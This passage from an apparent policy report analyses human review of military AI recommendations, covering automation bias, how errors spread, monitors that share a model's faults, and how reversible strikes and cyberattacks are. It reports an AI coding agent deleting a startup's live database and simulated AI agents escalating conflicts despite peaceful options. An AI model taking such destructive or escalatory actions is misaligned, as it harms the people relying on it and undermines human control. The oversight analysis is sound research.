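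The reported accuracies imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher than with the old one (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale). Some justified these mistakes by saying that the agent's steps looked reasonable, so an explanation can persuade a reviewer without giving them any independent evidence.

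### Workload, missing context and lost skill

Making corrections more work can by itself lower the catch rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. Many approval screens also make correction harder, because approving a recommendation takes one click while rejecting it requires a written reason. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference.

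Richard and colleagues report that in studies of people supervising remote vehicles, the time available to intervene often predicts a successful takeover better than experience does. They also expect approvals to rise as a system proves reliable and approving becomes a habit.

A reviewer may also lack the context needed to notice an error. One participant in the programming study accepted code after running the tests because they knew what result to expect but didn't understand everything the code did. An officer who starts a shift at midnight may not know, as the previous officer did, that a crowd near a bridge is there for the village's night market. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data. A reviewer who doesn't know what those data covered can't tell when the system is in such a setting.

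Loss of skill is harder to measure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that officers who repeatedly defer to AI may become less able to make difficult assessments alone, but they give no figures. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. These results suggest that skill helps reviewers, but they don't show that using AI erodes it.

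A good catch rate may still fall as reviewers are replaced. The first reviewers will usually have learned the work before the system arrived, so they may do well on a test. Their successors may never have built a target list by hand, and so may have less basis for doubting one.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

Professionals doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias than these experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. When such experts did show the bias in other studies, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies used paid online participants with little stake in the result.

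Other differences suggest that officers would catch fewer errors than the participants in these experiments. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin's final experiment were wrong, and people who meet errors that often may stay more alert than officers who see one error in every 20 recommendations. In the aircraft experiments, participants answered before seeing the advice, whereas many command systems show the machine's answer first, which gives the user less chance to form an independent view. Laboratory participants also don't face an enemy trying to deceive both them and the software.

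Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that experiments can predict how people will perform with complex systems. They regard such systems as essentially unpredictable and prefer to learn by observing the work itself. Their doubts are a good reason not to use the 39% from a programming study in a calculation about air strikes. The experiments are more useful for choosing what to test in a headquarters, such as errors from a shared source or advice that looks well explained.

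### Correct outputs that reviewers reject

Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If they reject a share f of the correct ones, the number lost is n × (1 − e) × f. With 950 correct recommendations out of 1,000 and a false rejection rate of 10%, the force loses 95. If the same reviewers have a catch rate of 80%, they stop 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations, so 95 of their 135 rejections are mistaken.

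Setting aside the reviewers' time, the review does more good than harm if a wrong action is more than about 2.4 times (95 divided by 40) as harmful as the loss of a correct one. With a catch rate of 20%, the threshold is 9.5 times. Most people would accept losing 2.4 or even 9.5 correct actions to avoid bombing a clinic, but probably not to prevent a wasted flight. Rejecting a correct strike can also lead to deaths, if the target was a launcher about to fire.

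Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

How often reviewers reject correct answers is uncertain. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's final experiment rejected only 2 of 48 correct answers. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials in both of their groups. Judging by the number of trials, that figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it isn't a false rejection rate.

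Reviewers may also replace a good recommendation with a worse one, a possibility the formulas leave out. The participants in the UC Merced experiment were wrong about 30% of the time before the robot spoke. If people with that error rate freely overruled a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would do more harm than good unless they could tell which of its answers to doubt. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

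### Testing reviewers before fielding

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors in an exercise and count how many the reviewers stop. Testers should also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject. Some of the planted errors should also appear in a source that reviewers normally use to check the machine. Otherwise the test will miss cases in which the machine and the source are wrong together. Testers can also remove a real target from the list of recommended targets and see whether any reviewer asks about it.

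A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, that range would mean between 4 and 21 wrong actions. Narrowing the margin to about plus or minus ten percentage points takes up to 100 planted errors, and more if the same few people review them all.

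At a realistic error rate of 5%, a test needs 2,000 recommendations to include 100 errors. Planting errors more densely shortens the test but can change how people behave. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medical decisions, made a quarter of its simulated AI's recommendations wrong, aiming for enough errors to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. A force could run a short test with many errors to compare types of mistake, and a longer one with few errors to see whether reviewers stay attentive.

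The next step is to withhold the AI's recommendation in some cases. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) propose choosing those cases at random, so that testers can compare the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone. The emergency study added a useful fourth condition, in which people saw the AI's summary of the information but no recommendation.

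Suppose officers working without the machine's answer mistake the water tanker for a launcher 30% of the time, and officers who see the machine's wrong answer do so 60% of the time. About half of the errors in the second group then come from a poor picture, which training against automation bias will not fix, and the rest come from the machine's advice. One possible remedy is to have officers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, though it takes time.

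Testers should also record how long each review takes. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the fault, so requiring a minimum review time might not raise the catch rate. But if officers spend the same few seconds on simple and difficult cases, they probably aren't checking the difficult ones.

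Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. The recorded reason shows whether the reviewer found the actual error or rejected a bad strike because of something unrelated, such as the weather. These records remain useful after the system is fielded, when nobody knows which recommendations are wrong. If reviewers approve 99% of 1,000 recommendations, they have rejected ten. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, they have caught at most ten of 50 errors, or 20%.

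One test before fielding won't be enough. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to test people who use the same tool repeatedly, since their behaviour may change as they get used to it. CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators in lethal operations and regular certification for units. The software will also change, since the Pentagon wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Reviewers who have learned to spot one model's mistakes may not recognise the next one's.

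## Estimating how far an error spreads before anyone stops it

An officer who approves every action also slows the system down. If each approval takes three minutes, the system completes at most 20 actions an hour, however fast the software is. When something goes wrong, the system does less damage before people notice and switch it off, even if the approving officer never spots a mistake.

### Action rate times stopping time

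The stopping time runs from the first wrong action to the moment the system has halted. A rough estimate of what happens in between is:

actions before the halt = action rate × stopping time

Suppose a database goes out of date, and people need 40 minutes to notice and halt the system that relies on it. In that time, an agent that takes 600 actions an hour completes 400, while a human-reviewed process that takes 20 an hour completes about 13. If the outdated data makes a quarter of these actions wrong, the agent takes 100 wrong actions and the reviewed process takes about 3, even if the reviewers approve everything. If the reviewed process ran at the agent's speed, reviewers would have to catch about 97% of the errors to keep the number of wrong actions that low.

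The reviewed process makes mistakes at the same rate per action. It comes out ahead only because somebody halts it early, and in those 40 minutes it also gets only about 10 useful things done, compared with the agent's 300. The size of its advantage depends on how people discover the fault:

| How the fault comes to light | Wrong actions by the agent | Wrong actions by the reviewed process |
|---|---|---|
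| People halt either system after 40 minutes | 100 | 3 |
| People notice after ten wrong actions, then need ten minutes to halt the system | 35 | 11 |
| Nobody notices, and the job ends after 400 actions | 100 | 100 |

In the second case, the agent's speed helps to expose the fault. It takes its tenth wrong action after four minutes, while the reviewed process takes two hours to reach that point. But speed can also hide a fault if the system produces so many results that nobody looks at them closely.

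Human approval doesn't guarantee a slow pace either. Thirty officers who each approve 20 actions an hour bring the total back to 600, and one officer who approves a list of 50 with a single click can go even faster. On the first day of the Iran war, Maven-assisted strikes hit about 42 targets an hour. At that pace, 28 targets would be struck during a 40-minute stopping time.

### What determines the stopping time

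Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do after a failure, before a person could correct it. For a weapon, this depends on how dangerous each action is, how fast engagements happen, how long correction takes, and the weapon's range and ammunition. Ammunition limits the estimate above, since a drone with four missiles can't carry out 400 strikes.

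Scharre compares several radar-hunting weapons that share a flaw in their targeting software. The HARM, a missile that a crew fires at a particular radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, and the crew can stop firing more. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can destroy only one wrong target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out.

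To stop a failing system, someone has to notice the problem, work out what is happening, decide to intervene and get the order through. Any of these steps can be slow. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to find that one vital valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another was stuck open. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the order to halt may never arrive, and the error may continue until the drone runs out of fuel.

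Scharre compares a person in the loop to a circuit breaker, because the pause for approval keeps one failure from leading directly to another. The main military evidence comes from the US Patriot air defence system, which had only 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of them against friendly aircraft. On 24 March, a Patriot crew accepted the computer's misidentification of a British Tornado and shot the jet down. On 2 April, another crew responded to a false missile track by making its battery ready to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, and the missile hit a US Navy jet.

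The crews failed to prevent the deaths in either incident, but Scharre argues that they regained control quickly and that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is plausible, though nobody can test it. Human control also gave only incomplete protection. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

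### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't stop a faulty program quickly enough. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Before 1 August, a technician installing new code missed one of the program's eight servers. A setting that activated the new code on the other seven activated an old, unused function on that server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of that function that counted completed trades, so the function no longer stopped when an order had been filled.

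In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person approving 20 trades an hour would have let through 15 in that time. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't usually read messages of that type. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up. Their monitoring tool didn't display the firm's limits, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. Staff then searched for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way.

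The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An instruction to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault could have prevented much of the loss. Knight had also been warned about stale data ten months earlier, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test. It fixed that system but still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

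The comparison with war has limits. Knight's program contained no AI model, and it could trade without using fuel or ammunition. An agent that sends messages or edits a shared map could come closer to Knight's speed than one that moves drones. Knight could also see its growing position within minutes, whereas a force may not learn for days that it has struck the wrong building.

Switching a system off is also harder in war. Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting, but an air defence unit that shuts down during an attack may lose the people it protects. An enemy who knows this might try to trigger a false alarm just before attacking.

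### One fault in many copies

The estimate so far covers a single agent. If ten headquarters run copies of it with the same stale database, the 100 wrong actions become 1,000. Halting one copy leaves the other nine running unless somebody realises they have the same fault.

Scharre sees a major difference between people and machines in how errors repeat. One person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. A flaw in one weapon's software probably exists in every weapon of that type. The difference is smaller when the fault lies in the data, because ten human staffs who used the stale database would all be wrong too. Identical software is also easier to repair, since one update can correct every copy.

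Buying models from several companies reduces the risk of shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

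*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators scored between four and six on the same measure.

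The pattern also appears in forecasting, which is closer to predicting what an enemy will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3.

None of these tests used military data, and many of the models are now old, so the figures don't apply directly to identifying vehicles. But if more accurate models share more errors, better models won't necessarily solve the problem. A commander whose three systems all identify a vehicle as a launcher may have little more evidence than one system would give.

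### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Errors can also spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered the same ten factual questions about each article. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average relative loss of about 6% per rewrite. A newer model summarising intelligence reports would probably lose less, since GPT-3.5 was much weaker and some of its instructions asked for a humorous tone.

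A false statement can also gain credibility as it spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions. In chains of agents, the error passed from one agent to the next. In the researchers' model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error that several others have mentioned. In the convoy example, a planning agent might find the "unoccupied" label on the map, in a summary and in a message, and treat these as three separate reports even though they all came from one guess.

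Agents sometimes correct errors as well. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to false information and used the results to predict its effect on the group. When they gave extra evidence to the agent their method singled out, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points compared with giving none. A force might therefore benefit more from one good check at a weak point than from light checks everywhere.

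Switching off the agent that made the first mistake may not stop the error from spreading. If the brigade had halted its assistant at 13:20, the warehouse would still have been labeled "unoccupied" when the trucks arrived. For a group of agents, the stopping time runs until every program and person has stopped relying on the error.

### Opposing systems that react to each other

The estimate assumes a steady action rate, but an enemy's software can drive that rate up. Suppose two forces each use an agent to patrol a border, and each agent sends three drones for every two it detects. If one side starts with two drones, the other answers with three, and by the tenth response an agent is sending more than 100. At one minute per response, the escalation takes ten minutes. If officers took half an hour to approve each response, it would take five hours, and someone would have time to telephone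 the other side.

Neither agent in this example has malfunctioned, so a test of either one alone might find nothing wrong. The outcome depends on how the two interact. If each sent two drones for every three it detected, the confrontation would die down.

Hammond and colleagues use the "flash crash" of 2010 to show how quickly such a loop can run. The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another's sales. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Regulators responded with measures including automatic trading halts when prices fall too fast. Armed forces have no arbiter who can call a halt in this way, as Scharre points out.

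Language models may also tend to escalate. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five models tested escalated in some form, even when they had peaceful options. A simulation can't show how often this would happen in a real crisis, where officers would see some of the models' moves.

Annett and Giordano argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace, and that systems built for speed may fall into cycles of action and reaction. But a commander can slow only one side. If the commander halts the patrol agent, the opponent's agent keeps running, and the opponent may read the sudden pause as weakness or preparation for an attack.

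### When a machine can stop the error faster

A supporter of automation could reply that software can detect and halt errors much faster than people can. The Knight Capital case is good evidence for this. The SEC noted that the firm had no control that compared the orders leaving its program with those entering it. Such a control could have detected within seconds that 212 orders had become thousands.

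This kind of monitor works well when a fault shows up in something easy to measure, such as a count or the age of a record. It also needs data that the fault hasn't affected, and it must be able to stop the system. If it halts the 600-an-hour agent within one minute, the agent completes at most 10 actions, fewer than the 13 in the reviewed process.

The faults that the monitor misses can outweigh this advantage. Suppose the monitor halts the agent within a minute for 90% of faults, and people take 40 minutes to stop it for the rest. The agent then completes an average of 49 actions per fault, most of them during the faults that the monitor misses. To match the reviewed process, the monitor would have to catch about 99% of faults.

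An automated monitor may miss far more errors if it shares the agent's fault. However fast it is, it will confirm the agent's mistakes, just like a human reviewer who relies on the same stale database. A Soviet false alarm in 1983, which Scharre recounts, shows the value of knowledge from outside the system. The satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. A second computer using the same satellite data would probably have produced the same false alarm.

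Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this problem. Suppose two models judge the same false claims. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent accepts 10% of false claims and the monitor accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both, so the monitor misses one in 20 of the agent's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25, about the level that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, 2.1% get past both, and the monitor misses about one in five. In the worst case, the agent also accepts every false claim that the monitor accepts, and the monitor misses half of the agent's mistakes.

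Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but made little difference to how often both accepted the same false claim. When the researchers used the models' internal activity to judge claims, one method gave a rate of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and another gave 8.4% and 8.9%. Each model's accuracy affected the rate more than its family did.

A monitor can expose some shared errors without having the correct answers. It could ask both models whether one vehicle is heavier than another and, separately, whether it is lighter. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. In tests of text answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. The rest were wrong but consistent, so this check could not distinguish them from correct answers.

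The same weakness can distort a force's view of a whole operation. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that commanders may judge the effects of an action through the data system that recommended it. If the system mistook a water tanker for a launcher, it may record a destroyed launcher after the strike, and the force will count the error as a success.

A limit on the number of actions caps the errors without anyone having to detect the fault first. Suppose the agent must stop after every 50 actions until an officer has checked a sample against another source. The stale database can then cause only about 13 wrong actions before the first check. But at 600 actions an hour, the agent reaches its limit every five minutes, so the force must either keep an officer free for these checks or leave the agent idle for much of the day.

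## Judging whether an effect can be undone

An error rate counts a wasted drone flight and a bombed clinic as one error each. An officer can recall the drone and lose only some fuel, but nobody can undo the bombing. An error rate that is acceptable for one kind of action may therefore be far too high for another.

### Four classes of effect

Effects fall into four classes, depending on what people can do about them afterwards:

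- **Fully reversible:** people can restore the earlier situation at almost no cost, before anyone comes to harm.
- **Recoverable at a cost:** people can restore it, but only with money, work or time.
- **Open only to compensation:** the loss stands, but money or a substitute can make up for much of it.
- **Permanent:** nothing can restore or make up for what is gone.

| Action | Usual class | What can make it worse |
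|---|---|---|
| Moving a sensor | Fully reversible | Something important happens in the place it left |
| Sending a message | Fully reversible until the recipient acts | The recipient moves troops or opens fire |
| Jamming a radio signal | Fully reversible once the transmitter stops | Someone needs the signal in an emergency |
| Blocking a computer service for a while | Fully reversible, or recoverable at a cost | A hospital or fire service depends on it |
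| Deleting data | Recoverable at a cost | There is no usable backup |
| Striking an empty building | Open only to compensation | The building was not empty |
| Striking people | Permanent | n/a |

Jamming is among the easiest effects to reverse because it drowns out a signal without breaking the radio. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, counts both jamming and naval blockades as relatively reversible. But switching off a jammer can't undo harm that occurred while it was on, such as the death of a patient whose ambulance couldn't use its radio.

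The class therefore depends on the consequences as much as on the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' AI agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 600 actions an hour would take about five irreversible ones. The figure comes from mostly civilian work, and Anthropic's own model classified each action separately. That method would probably class drone B's move in the convoy example as reversible because the drone could fly back, regardless of what it had missed in the meantime.

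It can be hard to tell whether deleted data can be recovered, even after the deletion has happened. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of the start-up PocketOS in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data, so a single command could erase both, and that it required no confirmation. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. With that delay, the same mistaken command can be fully reversed for two days.

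### The last moment to stop

Every action has a last moment at which someone can still stop it. For an artillery shell, that moment is the firing. For a missile that accepts an abort command, it may be a few seconds before impact. Suppose such a missile takes six minutes to reach the suspected launcher, and in the fourth minute an officer sees villagers filling buckets from the target. The officer can still send the missile into an empty field. If the unit had fired a shell, the officer could not have stopped it.

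An abort option is useful only if someone keeps watching, the radio link works and there is a safe place for the missile to come down. After launch, the officer is on the loop rather than in it, because the missile hits the target unless someone intervenes. Having the option is therefore a poor reason to launch on weaker evidence, though it is a good reason to keep checking after launch.

A message can usually be corrected with little harm until its recipient acts on it. If an assistant wrongly tells a platoon to hold west of a bridge, the error may do no harm if it is corrected within two minutes. If the correction takes half an hour, the platoon has lost that time, and if the enemy has reached the bridge by then, no correction will restore the chance to cross. Another program may act on a message within milliseconds, which leaves no practical chance to withdraw it.

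An effect can be undone only if people notice the error while there is still time to act. If staff need 40 minutes to discover that a database is out of date, they will be too late to abort a missile with a six-minute flight, but they will have time to cancel a deletion that is delayed by 48 hours. Designers can add such delays where speed matters little, for example by holding routine supply orders for an hour.

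### Switching services off and on again

Attacks on computers seem easier to undo than bombing, since the victim can often replace damaged data with a correct copy. The research organisation RAND (2009) judged that permanent effects are hard to produce in cyberspace. But harm to the things that depended on a computer can remain after the computer is restored.

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, during the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Many early reports credited a cyberattack. In CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026), the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery calls a cyberattack "reversible, so it's temporary", and suggests that one may have preceded strikes on the grid. Videos show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil at substations, and experts said this damage alone could explain the outages. A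 Venezuelan engineer said the affected areas were dark for a couple of hours, longer than a cyberattack alone would suggest. The Pentagon had not confirmed any cyberattack on the grid, so the case is poor evidence of how reversible such attacks are.

Even a temporary loss of power can be deadly. *Layered Ambiguity*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports of 26 deaths during an earlier Venezuelan blackout, in 2019, as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Most experts blamed decaying infrastructure rather than an attack, but a power cut endangers a patient on a ventilator whatever the cause. An attacker who planned to restore the power after an hour would have to know which hospitals had working generators.

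### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that a security firm reported in June 2010, was selective in what it damaged but spread much more widely. It reprogrammed Siemens industrial controllers and hid the changes from their operators. Its probable target was Iran's plant at Natanz, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes Stuxnet's main attack cycle. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet commanded the motors to speed up towards 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which a centrifuge's rotor would fly apart. It then restored normal settings and waited about 27 days before commanding the motors to slow towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes.

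Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, because these centrifuges often broke anyway and the researchers could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet targeted. If Stuxnet did break the centrifuges, Iran could restore the software's settings but not the broken machines, although the plant as a whole could recover at a cost.

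Stuxnet's designers had to let it spread because Natanz's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to reach them on something like a USB stick. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, ten initial infections at five organisations led to about 12,000 more in the samples the company collected. By late September 2010, Symantec estimated that about 100,000 computers were infected, 40% of them outside Iran, and it had seen infected addresses in more than 155 countries.

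Stuxnet had some built-in limits. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after the third infection, and the worm would not install itself after 24 June 2012. More importantly, it altered only controllers that matched a particular description, so most owners of infected computers had to remove the worm but did not have to repair any machinery. But its makers could not count on being able to call it off. The target computers probably had no outside connection, so Stuxnet carried everything it needed for the sabotage, and an order to stop might never have reached it.

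When Stuxnet was discovered, the attackers lost access that they could not easily replace. Stuxnet relied on four unpatched Windows flaws and two stolen digital certificates that made its files look legitimate. By mid-October 2010, the issuer had revoked both certificates and Microsoft had fixed at least three of the flaws. Anyone else secretly using those flaws lost them too. The attackers had probably finished their first attack by then, but a force that exposes a secret way into a network for a minor purpose may not have that access when it needs it. Others could also study the code, and Albright and colleagues warned that a hostile country might attack American facilities with a modified version.

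### NotPetya

NotPetya spread faster than Stuxnet and did not select its victims in the same way. Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017, through an update to tax software that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used. It combined two tools, EternalBlue and Mimikatz. EternalBlue exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for five years, until hackers stole and published the tool. Mimikatz took passwords from a computer's memory, so NotPetya could also enter computers whose owners had fixed the flaw.

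The shipping company Maersk had the tax software on a computer in Odessa. Its technology chief told Computer Weekly that NotPetya infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, when it "basically ran out of things to infect". Stopping it after ten minutes would therefore have been too late. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the company's global network, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021).

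Maersk had backups of most individual servers but no separate backup of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that map the network and control who can use what. Each was supposed to help restore the others, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria, and a colleague flew it from there to Britain.

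With that copy, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although full recovery took nearly two months. Its chairman put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. Recovery was possible only because a power cut in Ghana had kept the copy offline. As at PocketOS, the other backups failed because the action that damaged the originals could also reach them. A force that relies on backups should keep one offline and practise restoring from it.

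NotPetya also harmed people who had no part in the conflict with Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost surgery, radiology and other critical computer systems for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The drug maker Merck could not fill some vaccine orders.

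Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, traced the losses through supply chains. By their conservative estimate, customers of the companies directly hit lost $7.3 billion, four times what those companies lost themselves. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, and some ended their relationships with the affected suppliers. The researchers found no significant losses one step further along the chain. Even a complete list of the target computers would not have shown an attacker most of the harm.

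Crosignani and colleagues describe NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine as inadvertent, while Steinberg and colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies that did business in Ukraine. NotPetya also hit two large Russian state companies, Rosneft and Gazprom, so its makers evidently did not control where it went. Rowe argues in *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons* that such attacks can be almost as hard to control as biological weapons.

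### Attacks designed to be reversed

Some researchers have proposed building the repair into the attack. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, describes four methods:

- The attacker encrypts the victim's data and hands over the key when the fighting ends.
- The attacker scrambles programs or data in a recorded order, then reverses each step.
- The attacker intercepts data on its way to the victim, stores it and delivers it later.
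- The attacker makes a working computer display false error messages, then reveals the trick.

A neutral body such as the United Nations could hold the key, so that the victim would not have to trust the attacker. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), the researcher Max Smeets said that reversibility could also help the attacker coerce an opponent and make more operations legally possible. An attacker who can offer to give the data back is in a stronger bargaining position than one who has destroyed it.

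Reversing the attack then depends on keeping the key or the record of changes. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, as if payment would unlock the victim's files, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes. To the victim, it would have looked much like Rowe's first method. The cyber agents now in development would need to log every change they make and protect that log, or an attack meant to be reversible could accidentally become permanent.

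Rowe acknowledges other limits. If a computer that controls a hospital respirator stops responding, the patient can die before anyone sends the key. Victims may distrust their computers long after the attacker has admitted to a deception. Reversal becomes harder with time, because the attacker's instructions may no longer work if the victim has disconnected the network or installed the wrong backup. The victim also needs to know who attacked, which defeats the purpose of a covert operation.

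The Russian-linked cyberattacks on Georgia in 2008 were almost fully reversible. They mostly flooded websites with traffic, and repairs were fairly simple once the flooding stopped. But the attacks coincided with an invasion, and the Georgian government could not use its websites to tell people what to do. Having the websites working again a week later could not make up for the advice people had missed.

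Reversibility could also make attacks more common by making their consequences less serious. Rowe acknowledges this, but expects the risk of outrage, sanctions and counterattacks to deter states anyway. That may be too optimistic for small attacks, where an attacker can promise to restore everything and expect a mild response.

### When waiting is worth the risk

For an effect that nobody can undo, the most useful precaution is often to wait for better evidence. Waiting has a price, because the target may leave. Suppose a target is genuine with probability p and worth V if the force strikes it, while a mistaken strike does harm H. Striking now is worth, on average:

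pV − (1 − p)H

Suppose instead that the force can wait until it knows for certain what the target is, but that a genuine target escapes in the meantime with probability q. The force then strikes only genuine targets that are still there, which is worth:

p(1 − q)V

Waiting is better when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)H > qpV

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids on average, and the right side is the value it loses. If the suspected launcher has a 90% chance of being real and a 30% chance of escaping, waiting is better when a mistaken strike does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the vehicle could be a water tanker with villagers around it, most people would wait.

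| Situation (V = 1) | p | q | Wait if H is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected launcher | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Same launcher, with a drone following it | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Launcher identified with more certainty | 0.99 | 0.3 | 29.7 |

A fully reversible action can make it less risky to delay a permanent one. In the example, sending a drone to follow the vehicle reduces its chance of escape to 5%, which lowers the threshold from 2.7 to 0.45. The drone flight itself is rarely worth delaying unless it would leave something important unwatched, because little harm follows if the vehicle turns out to be a tanker.

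The answer is very sensitive to p. If the software reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time in such cases, the commander will use a threshold of 29.7 instead of the correct 2.7, which makes a strike more likely. A commander therefore needs to know how often the software has been right at a given confidence level in similar conditions.

Waiting also rarely resolves every doubt. If a second look would catch only half of the mistaken targets and the force would strike the rest, the threshold doubles to 5.4. A second look at the same outdated database may catch none, in which case waiting only gives the target time to leave.

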